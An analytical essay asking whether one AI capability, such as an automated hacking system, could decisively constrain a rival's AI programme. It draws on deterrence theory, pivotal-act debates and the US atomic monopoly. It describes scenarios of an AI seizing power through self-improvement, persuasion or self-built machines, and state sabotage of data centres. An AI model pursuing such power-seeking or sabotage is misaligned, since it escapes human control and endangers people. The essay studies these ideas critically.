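# Whether a single AI capability can decisively shift strategic competition

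## What would it mean for one capability to be decisive?

Governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a field of strategic competition, with the United States and China as the main rivals, and AI companies also compete with one another. Much of the debate is about who has the overall lead in models, chips or economic strength. A narrower claim is that a single AI capability could be enough to hold back a rival that has neither accepted limits nor lost a war. A capability here means something that an AI system can reliably do, such as breaking into computer networks, defending them, finding hidden weapons or automating research.

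If one state had an AI system that found and exploited software flaws far better than anyone else's people or machines, could it use that system to stop a rival's AI programme? Military planners already have an interest in the answer. According to *Pentagon initiates creation of AI tools for automated cyberattacks*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's account of a Financial Times article, the US Department of Defense opened talks with large technology companies about AI tools that would find weak points in China's power grids and utilities. The main targets were power plants near data centres, since shutting them down could cut off the computing power that Chinese AI runs on. Judging whether such a tool would work requires defining what counts as stopping a programme and what counts as the tool having caused it to stop.

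### Constraint short of domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the most extreme kind of lead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would enable the holder to "achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition, under which the holder gets its way through every instrument of power and can also stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage.

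Both definitions set a very high bar. A state that could wreck every large city on Earth might still fall short, because domination may also require safety from present and future attacks, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

The question about the hacking system is weaker because it asks only about constraining a rival, which means delaying, halting or limiting what the rival can do without its full cooperation and without defeating it. A state that sets its rival's largest AI project back by two years has constrained that rival, even though the rival keeps its army, its government and its other ambitions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reserves "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will. Below it is "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries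 while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A capability that only slowed a rival's AI work would rank lower still, but it would count as constraint. Nuclear weapons do not rule out such pressure. Sam Winter-Levy, who has written on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

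Delay is the mildest form of constraint. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (2025) describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The firm claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The method is redacted in the version TIME saw, so outsiders can't check the claim. Even if it is right, it concerns only one data centre. A developer with a dozen sites could move its work, and the programme as a whole might lose only weeks.

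A ceiling goes further, in that the rival can keep building systems but none above a certain level. A hacking system might impose a ceiling if it could find and spoil every training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) above a given size but didn't detect smaller runs. Under a halt, the rival builds no new systems of the relevant kind. General obedience means the rival also follows the holder's wishes on other matters, such as trade or territory.

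Some of the best-known evidence against decisive advantages is mainly about obedience. Mateusz cites the US wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which he counts as failures by a much stronger country to settle who would govern a weaker one. He adds North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. These cases show that superior power can achieve little when success depends on what the other side chooses, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can delay a rival. Although the United States could not make Afghanistan govern itself as Washington wished, it could probably have easily kept the Taliban from building a large data centre.

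### Force and threats

A state can hold back a rival by overpowering it or by influencing its choices. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling called the first brute force and the second coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Breaking into a data centre's control software and burning out its chips is brute force, because the rival loses the chips whatever it would have preferred. Coercion depends on what the rival wants and fears, and a coercive threat works best when nobody has to carry it out.

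Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". Hackers can destroy a rival's chips, but that alone can't make its engineers let inspectors in or refrain from ordering new chips. A lasting halt to AI work would therefore need either fresh attacks each time the rival rebuilt or the rival's consent under pressure.

Deterrence is coercion that keeps a rival from acting. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, analysed it alongside defence. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, explains that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions and defence on its capabilities. Snyder also separated deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. With punishment, the owner of the hacking system threatens to shut down the rival's ports and banks if the rival starts a training run above a set size.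 The run might succeed, but the damage would outweigh the benefit. With denial, the rival doesn't spend money on the run because it believes intruders would corrupt the model before training finished. Cold War writers used the term denial for an invader facing a strong defence, so applying it to sabotage on the rival's own soil stretches the term, though the rival's reasoning is much the same.

Yamashita sets out a simple model of that reasoning, which he credits to the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be aggressor believes that

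p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the deterring state retaliates, C the cost to the aggressor, R the damage it expects from retaliation and B the benefit of going ahead. Punishment usually combines a low p with a high R, since a state hesitates to carry out a threat that could bring devastation on itself. Denial usually combines a high p with a low R.

A larger threat can deter a rival less than a smaller one if the rival doubts it will be carried out. In an invented example, the rival values its training run at 100, which it gets only if the threat isn't carried out. If it sees a 5% chance that a threat to inflict losses of 1,000 is real, its expected loss is 50 and its expected gain is 95, so it goes ahead. With an 80% chance of sabotage that would inflict a loss of only 40, its expected loss is 32 and its expected gain is 20, so it holds off.

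Compellence is harder. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, coined the word for threats that make an adversary do something, and he noted that making an adversary stop what it is already doing is much the same. Suppose the rival's training run is under way, and the owner of the hacking system cuts power to one data centre after another, promising to restore it once the rival shuts the project down. Such a campaign needs a deadline. The coercer must be able to keep up the pressure until it works and end it when the rival complies, because otherwise the rival gains nothing by complying. Cutting power suits this better than burning out chips, because power can be restored. The rival also needs some assurance that a second demand won't follow the first.

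Large AI programmes already exist, so demanding that a rival end one is compellence. Compliance would also have to last for years, and in such cases Schelling thought the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees serious obstacles to deterring the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), because the threatening state can't say clearly what it forbids or recognise when a rival is getting close. She considers threats against particular uses of AI more workable, but accepts that putting energy supplies, data centres and chips at risk could influence a rival's decisions. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each state expects rivals to sabotage its bid for AI dominance,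 relies on that kind of threat.

Professionals confuse these terms too. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an unpublished draft of a US joint military publication used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. This confusion could affect decisions as well as wording, because a planner who has a tool for destroying data centres could easily mistake it for one that closes down programmes.

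### What "by itself" can mean

Strictly speaking, no capability does anything by itself. Lonergan stresses that AI is not a military capability in its own right and, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, likens it to electricity, which makes other equipment and work possible. The Pentagon's plan fits that description. According to UNN, former senior CIA officials expect AI to take over the search for ways into a network, trying a great many very quickly. Someone still has to choose the power plant, know which data centre it feeds, keep the access secret and give the order.

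The claim about single capabilities would be false if "by itself" meant without any of those people. It would be nearly trivial if the phrase meant with everything a superpower owns, since the United States can already do a great deal of harm to a rival without new AI.

"Decisive" is more usefully defined by comparing two cases that differ only in whether the holder has the capability. The holder's organisation, intelligence, armed forces and political will stay the same, as does the rival's starting position. The capability is decisive if the rival ends up constrained only when the holder has it. Much depends on what the holder lacked beforehand. A state that had target lists and was willing to attack, and lacked only enough skilled hackers, might get a different outcome from an AI hacker. For a state whose leaders would never risk attacking a nuclear power's grid, ten thousand new ways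 into that grid would not change the outcome.

This comparison fixes only the starting position. The rival will patch its software, hit back or build a similar system, and the outcome includes the effects of those responses. Whether a capability is decisive also depends on who holds it and when. In an example from the EA Forum, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Similarly, a hacking system that was decisive for a state with spies and an army could do much less for a company that had neither.

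What counts as "one capability" is also unclear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a project might aim for a specific strategic capability, which could be much safer than building superintelligence first and an unspecified weapon afterwards. Some people in AI safety have hoped for a "pivotal act", a single AI-enabled action that lastingly stops others from building dangerous AI. Superintelligence doesn't fit the phrase "one capability" well because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, it would speed up all later military innovation. Automated research is a borderline case because it is one skill that could produce many weapons.

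### Effect, duration and cost

Three tests can be put to any candidate. They are a working yardstick, not an established theory.

A capability passes the test of effect if it works on its target. The hacking system's target is the rival's whole AI programme, and wrecking one building or stealing one password may barely affect that programme.

A capability meets the test of duration if the rival cannot soon match it, repair the damage or get round it. The Gladstone estimate shows that duration can depend heavily on factors other than the attack, such as supply chains. Many data-centre components come mostly or only from China, and many have multi-year waiting lists. Gladstone expects that China would delay replacements for a damaged American site. An American attacker would need a different bottleneck to delay repairs in China, perhaps advanced chips.

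One test of a decisive capability is whether its holder can use or threaten to use it without unacceptable retaliation. This requirement is severe for outright dominance. According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive military advantage requires the ability to undermine a nuclear power's credible threat of retaliation. That would include its second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive a first attack. Imposing a smaller constraint on a rival may require less, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a six-month delay. But they could respond in other ways, and may act before the capability is used. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries may take preventive action if they see American AI as a grave enough threat, even if the advantage they fear is technically impossible.

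A capability can pass two of these tests and fail the third. Suppose that country A's hacking system finds a flaw in the cooling controls of country B's only large AI data centre. A uses the flaw to overheat the chips, and B's programme stops. B suspects A but can't prove it, and does nothing. Its engineers take the cooling controls off the network, install new chips and resume from a saved copy of the model five months later. The attack worked and B did not retaliate, so it failed only on duration, and only if A wanted more than a five-month delay. A can strike again with a new flaw, but each further breakdown makes the culprit easier to guess, and B may respond to the third by attacking A's own data centres.

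## Why do some think one AI capability could be enough?

In the last example, country A's hacking system stayed the same while country B's engineers worked round it. People who think one capability could be enough usually imagine something less static. Some imagine a system so far ahead that the rival's engineers couldn't work round it. Others expect a system that produces new capabilities faster than the rival can counter the old ones.

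The argument rests on four claims, though writers differ on which they stress. The first is that one capability, at a high enough level, can either stop a rival directly or give its holder the other capabilities needed to do so. The second is that this capability arrives in a jump, so the rival has nothing comparable when the holder first uses it. The third is that the holder can use it to do damage, protect itself or apply pressure before the rival reacts. The fourth is that the AI system does what its operators want.

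Evidence could count against each of these arguments. If AI systems became excellent at one task but stayed mediocre at the rest, nobody could rely on one skill to supply the others. If competing developers kept reaching each new level within months of one another, no developer would jump far ahead.

### One skill that brings the others

The idea that an AI can use one skill to gain the others is best known from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He listed six kinds of task and said that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

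| Superpower | The skill | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting in pursuit of distant goals | Overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruit supporters, sway governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Seize computers, steal money, hijack infrastructure |
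| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Create weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Doing valuable intellectual work | Earn money to buy influence and resources |

Bostrom claimed that a system strong in one of these areas could use that strength to gain the others. A system strong in intelligence amplification could do this directly, by improving itself until it had the other five. A system good only at strategizing could plan how to gain them, for instance by making itself the system that human programmers most wanted to improve.

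He was less sure that anyone could build a system with only one superpower. Creating any superpower seemed to him to require AI with general, human-level ability, although he could imagine an engineering system that was brilliant at technology research and had no other skills.

Bostrom was writing about an AI that acts for itself and starts with almost nothing. A state already has money, planners and spies, so an AI skilled at economic productivity or strategizing might add little at first. The state would probably gain more from an AI that can research technology or improve itself. Some capabilities also take longer than others to turn into new ones. An AI could in principle improve its own code inside one data centre, but an AI that stole from banks to buy more chips would have to wait for delivery, which would give the banks time to notice.

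Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects that an AI could quickly convert its capabilities into power. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), he imagines an AI with little more than internet access. It orders DNA from commercial laboratories, receives proteins made from that DNA, and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that don't need human industry.

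In that story, an AI turns skill at design and persuasion into physical force within a few steps. The difficult step is the design, because engineers normally build many failed versions of a new kind of machine before one works. Yudkowsky accepts that a million failed attempts would be too expensive for an AI as well, so his AI would have to get the design nearly right by reasoning far beyond anything in its training. Factories of this kind remain hypothetical.

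### Superweapons and wonder weapons

Writers on national security tend to start with the weapon and say less about how AI would develop it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the breakthroughs they envision to the arrival of nuclear weapons. Such a "superweapon" could surprise rivals, and some versions might erode mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked first.

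*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes fears that AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. Not all analysts are so worried.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the belief in a decisive advantage as a distinct school of thought. It takes its examples from RAND, a US research organisation, and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. These examples include new weapons of mass destruction and billions of drones. A weapon that a small team could make from an AI's design might take a rival by surprise, but billions of drones would need motors, batteries, explosives and many factories, and a rival would see the factories being built.

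The version closest to a claim about one capability came from RAND's Jim Mitre, who described his work with his colleague Joel Predd to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He then described a "wonder weapon" that would find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences well enough to deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not strike back by cyber means.

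An enemy without working cyber forces would still have missiles, trade sanctions and saboteurs, and Mitre did not say how long the paralysis would last. The effects he named all fall well short of domination: an upset to the military balance in key regions, the spread of dangerous capabilities to others and a faster technology race. The strike could still amount to constraint if it also reached the computers the rival uses to train its AI, or if it left them open to later attacks.

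Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, also sees an advantage for whoever first gets AI that can attack and defend software. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls that advantage "significant but perishable".

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Mitre gives a probability for such a weapon. Mitre calls the emergence of AGI plausible and says that it "might" bring a wonder weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise write about what AI could do.

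Aschenbrenner is far more confident. He says that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap*, which quotes him, treats this as an assumption that needs support. It argues that superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because rivals could adjust to gradual change. The paper also quotes a milder statement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". A country can have that for decades without being able to shut down anyone else's research.

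The superweapon argument is therefore strongest as a warning that governments should prepare to be surprised by a weapon they can't yet describe. The prediction that such a weapon will exist and will work against a nuclear power rests mostly on an analogy with 1945.

### The pivotal act

Some people in AI safety reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They worry less about which country wins than about anyone building an AI that no one can control, so they are interested in a pivotal act that would stop every such project.

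The term "pivotal act" also has a broader use. In Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the entry *Pivotal act* uses it only for events that secure a win or make one far more likely. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market qualifies.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, because an ace will still be dealt. A two-year delay to a rival's project would certainly count as constraint, but by this standard it would be pivotal only if someone used the two years to change what happened afterwards.

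An act can also be pivotal without constraining anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. Competitors could still do their own research, but they would no longer lead the field.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can solve the problem by holding back. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so he expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He concludes that the leader must use its AI to stop them, which creates a dilemma. The system must be weak enough to be safe even if its builders got its goals wrong, but strong enough to stop every other project, and it must do something people can't already do.

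The last condition is necessary because there are opponents. If human effort were enough to stop every AI project on Earth, the people who want to stop them could do so today, but they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want the projects stopped. The AI therefore has to find a way to stop them that its own operators could not have found.

An AI that only wrote good arguments on social media might be safe enough, but it would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that there are "no pivotal weak acts".

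His usual example, which he does not recommend, is burning all GPUs, the graphics processing units on which much of AI runs. He chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be, and because he thinks every realistic candidate is politically unacceptable anyway.

The system would have to find the chips in data centres, offices and homes in every country, including any that governments had hidden. It would then have to physically reach each one. Yudkowsky suggests using tiny machines built atom by atom, which would have to work in surroundings far messier than any laboratory. Rehearsing would be difficult because people would notice the first failed attempt.

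Even complete success would leave the chip factories standing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they make 40 new chips a year for every 100 in use. They would replace the whole stock in two and a half years. A rival's largest project might need only 2 of those 100, and if the rival's government could take all new chips first, the project would have what it needed in under three weeks.

Critics of the idea made much the same objection. They expected governments to treat the people responsible as enemies, rebuild the factories and carry on with more hostility. They thought the team would need an AI that could defeat every army to prevent that, and might then have to become a world government itself.

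One defender of pivotal acts agreed that burning the chips would not be enough unless something also stopped people from making new ones. He suggested long-lived machines that kept destroying GPUs, or propaganda good enough to keep governments from turning hostile. A critic answered that engineers would design chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs. By this stage the single act has become permanent enforcement, as one would expect from Schelling's account of brute force.

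Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that a system able to do something this large cannot be narrow. Without that premise the dilemma goes away, because a system could be strong in the one skill that matters and safe because it had no others. He argues that the methods AI developers find most easily for solving the problems they care about will also solve problems they would rather the system didn't solve, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

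There is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and it can't hack, plan or deceive. But it learned from a large set of known protein structures, and no comparable data exists for machines that nobody has built. Some researchers still hope for a system that is superhuman at one branch of engineering and ordinary at everything else. If Yudkowsky is right, they won't get it, and "one capability" at this level just means one use of a system that can do much more.

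### Acting alone or through institutions

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against planning a pivotal act at all. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first careful developer left others free to continue, one of them would probably build something lethal. But he disagreed that the careful developer should therefore shut down the others by force. He argued that well before it had AGI, the developer would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could help bring in regulation.

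Critch also thought the intention would do harm long before anyone acted on it. A company that planned to wreck its competitors' hardware would have to hire people who were comfortable with hostility. Some would leave and talk about the plan. Competitors would fear for their property, and perhaps their safety, so they would hurry and take more risks. Once the team had its weapon, it would feel pressure to use it quickly. Critch objected to AI developers planning to build tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but not to the tools themselves.

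RAND's work gives this some support at the level of governments. In exercises about the sudden arrival of AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the US government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the same expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. People may be bolder in an exercise than in a crisis, but these findings suggest that a plan for a decisive capability could do harm years before the capability exists, and even if it never does.

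Instead of the single act, Critch proposed that many institutions and states change the world together in stages. In one version, they would make the whole internet far more secure and place pulse emitters around the world to shut down any hardware that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would control the emitters, who would inspect every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, since a vaguer plan sounds gentler only because it leaves that out.

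Others doubted that governments would act, since the world has not banned gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous), although its risks are easier to understand than those of AI and far less money depends on it. One critic complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without showing that acting together was more likely to work. He thought a lone actor's chances were orders of magnitude better. Critch answered that the critic was judging the act separately from the preparations it required.

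The example of virus research counts against hopes that a convincing demonstration will produce a ban. But Critch's objection matters more between states, because a nuclear power that learns of a competitor's plan can sabotage the project or threaten war, whereas a company can complain, sue or work faster.

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, took an intermediate position in 2022. He thought limited AI systems could help monitor dangerous projects, defend against attacks and deter people from launching them. No single system would have to stop everybody at once. One might look for signs of a large, hidden training run, while another fixed software flaws that a hostile AI would try to exploit. People and governments would decide what to do with the results.

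Yudkowsky's reply is that helpful systems of this kind may still leave some developer free to go ahead, and a partial barrier fails if one uncontrolled AI is enough for catastrophe. The standard is lower against a known rival state. Better monitoring could turn a vague suspicion into a specific demand, and better defences could weaken the threats the rival makes in response. But these gains would come from several capabilities together, along with a government willing to act on what they revealed, so Karnofsky's position is a poor argument for the power of any single capability.

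### From capability to power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, examines rivalry between the United States and China on the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. It argues that having AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply AGI to particular tasks, at a cost that compared well with other ways of doing them, and in some cases it might not be able to turn AGI into dominance at all.

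CNAS describes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and the resulting political effects. Only one of these concerns weapons. A loss of control could weaken the country that built the system.

In the testimony where he introduced the wonder weapon, Mitre also says the history of military innovation suggests that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, raises similar doubts about the battlefield. An AGI that could simulate a campaign in detail might find the route through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but an army would still lose heavily in taking it.

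These objections apply much more strongly to some capabilities than to others. A new missile shield needs radars, interceptors and trained crews, each of which takes years to prepare. A hacking system is software that attacks other software, so a state that had already chosen its targets could use it soon after getting it. This may be why so many of the examples involve cyberattacks. Proponents could add that a sufficiently able AI would speed up its own adoption by planning the factories and training the crews, though it could do little to speed up physical construction or legislative approval of the funding.

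A different problem is that if AI progresses gradually, perhaps no single step gives a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI advancing through numbered capability levels. People who want to race to AGI seem to expect that some level N would give its holder a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival at level N − 1. But a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 and still be unable to dominate one at level 29.

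They add that military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics would hold back production. A rival falling behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

People who think one capability could be enough usually point to an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one and a small lead becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid development would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that doesn't control its system can't use it to dominate anyone. They don't consider any of these points conclusive.

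Gradual improvement in a capability can abruptly change what a state is able to do. Suppose a rival has twelve data centres, any one of which could keep its programme going, so an attacker would have to disable them all. If the attacker has a 70% chance of disabling each site, independent of the others, its chance of disabling all twelve is 0.7¹², or about 1%. If the chance per site rises to 95%, the chance of disabling all twelve rises to 54%.

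Constraint may therefore have a threshold even where AI progress does not. But this calculation assumes the rival's defences are fixed, and a rival at level 29 would have its own system searching the same software for the same flaws. Each flaw the rival repaired would push the attacker back towards 70%.

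## Has sole possession of a weapon let a state control its rivals?

Wonder weapons and pivotal acts are still hypothetical, but from August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had neither lost a war to the United States nor accepted limits, and was working on its own bomb. If sole possession of a weapon is enough to hold back a competing programme, the American monopoly should have held back the Soviet programme.

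### The atomic monopoly

The American stockpile was tiny at first, though sources disagree on its size. The lower series in the table comes from the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, and the higher one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | US weapons, lower series | US weapons, higher series | Soviet weapons |
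|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Even the lower figures overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. In early 1947 the Americans probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and hardly anyone knew this. Even Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

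The United States first tried to control atomic technology by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country for violations. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before the details of control were worked out, and it refused to surrender its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

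The monopoly didn't prevent a direct challenge either. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but these planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons. American and British crews supplied the city by air for almost eleven months until Stalin lifted the blockade. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes. If so, the American threat worked as deterrence, which is how *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) classifies it.

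Some people wanted to go much further and use or threaten force. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. For a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Truman rejected preventive war. Many Americans found the idea repugnant, and a surprise attack might not have worked. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to force a surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about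 where Soviet atomic plants were.

US officials expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Its design closely followed that of the American plutonium bomb, using details supplied by spies. The American use of the bomb had also sped up the competition. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to get a Soviet bomb quickly.

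Downes and Glaser count Japan's surrender as a success for nuclear compellence, since Truman threatened further atomic attacks after the first. But Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union declared war on it between the two bombings. They list no case from the years of the American nuclear monopoly in which Washington demanded a change from the Soviet Union and backed the demand with a nuclear threat. The United States never tried to compel Stalin in that way, so its monopoly can't be said to have failed to do so.

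The small stockpile explains part of their caution. A government with fifty bombs, few aircraft able to carry them and no reliable target list had good reason to doubt that it could destroy a dispersed programme, and an attack would probably have led to a war for Europe. The stockpile can't be the whole explanation, though, because most other countries still had no nuclear weapons as the American arsenal grew enormously. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the United States had roughly 30,000 warheads and North Korea had none. North Korea held the crew for eleven months and never returned the ship.

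### Do nuclear weapons help to compel?

*Pueblo* could be an exception. To find out, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann analysed 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Their *Standoffs* (2017) counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

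By that measure, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%. Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and the two states' history of conflict. The predicted chance of success was then 41% for a non-nuclear challenger and 29% for a nuclear one, but with so few cases that gap could be due to chance. They conclude that nuclear weapons give challengers little or no help, not that they reduce the chance of success.

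Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what a state wants, and that using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm. A state that destroyed a disputed city could no longer gain it. It would also face sanctions, isolation and perhaps new nuclear-armed enemies, all over something it had previously managed without. *Standoffs* gives some evidence that nuclear states don't look ineffective simply because they make harder demands. Only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, where states resist most, compared with 72% for non-nuclear challengers.

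Others had reached the opposite conclusion. Beardsley and Asal (2009) found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises with non-nuclear ones. In a 2013 article, Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that nuclear superiority gives a state more resolve, because the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that the superior side is over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

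Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the 52 pairs came from only 20 crises, and that the side with more weapons won just 10 of them. Both descriptions can be accurate. In their list of outcomes, eight crises had no winner and the side with fewer weapons won only two, so having more weapons was more reliably associated with avoiding defeat than with winning. They also noted that many of the victories were cases of deterrence. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win, for instance, although the United States was defending the status quo.

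Kroenig also objected to their data. A reader commenting on their reply quoted him as saying that almost nothing in the data predicts success except a show of force, and that conventional weakness even seems to help a challenger. He thought the coding must be biased in favour of weak states.

In 2014 he and two colleagues re-examined the same threats in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*. They accept that success rates since 1945 have been about the same, at 10 of 49 attempts for nuclear states and 16 of 69 for the rest. But nuclear states attempted compellence about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and non-nuclear states once in every 16,000. Nuclear states therefore succeeded in about one in 5,000 opportunities, compared with one in 69,000 for non-nuclear states. All seven threats between nuclear-armed states came from the side with more warheads.

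The difference in attempts is large, but nuclear weapons may not have caused it. The United States and the Soviet Union had fleets, bases and interests all over the world, so they would have had more reasons to make demands even without the bomb. The seven threats between nuclear states are better evidence for Kroenig's argument, though the side with more warheads was often stronger in other ways too.

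Downes and Glaser think that both camps have mostly been studying the wrong cases. Of the 50 pairings with a nuclear-armed challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, only six involved a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser searched for actual nuclear threats since 1945 and found ten, of which three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that brought China back to border talks. The 30% success rate means little on its own, because reclassifying one of the ten cases would change it by ten percentage points.

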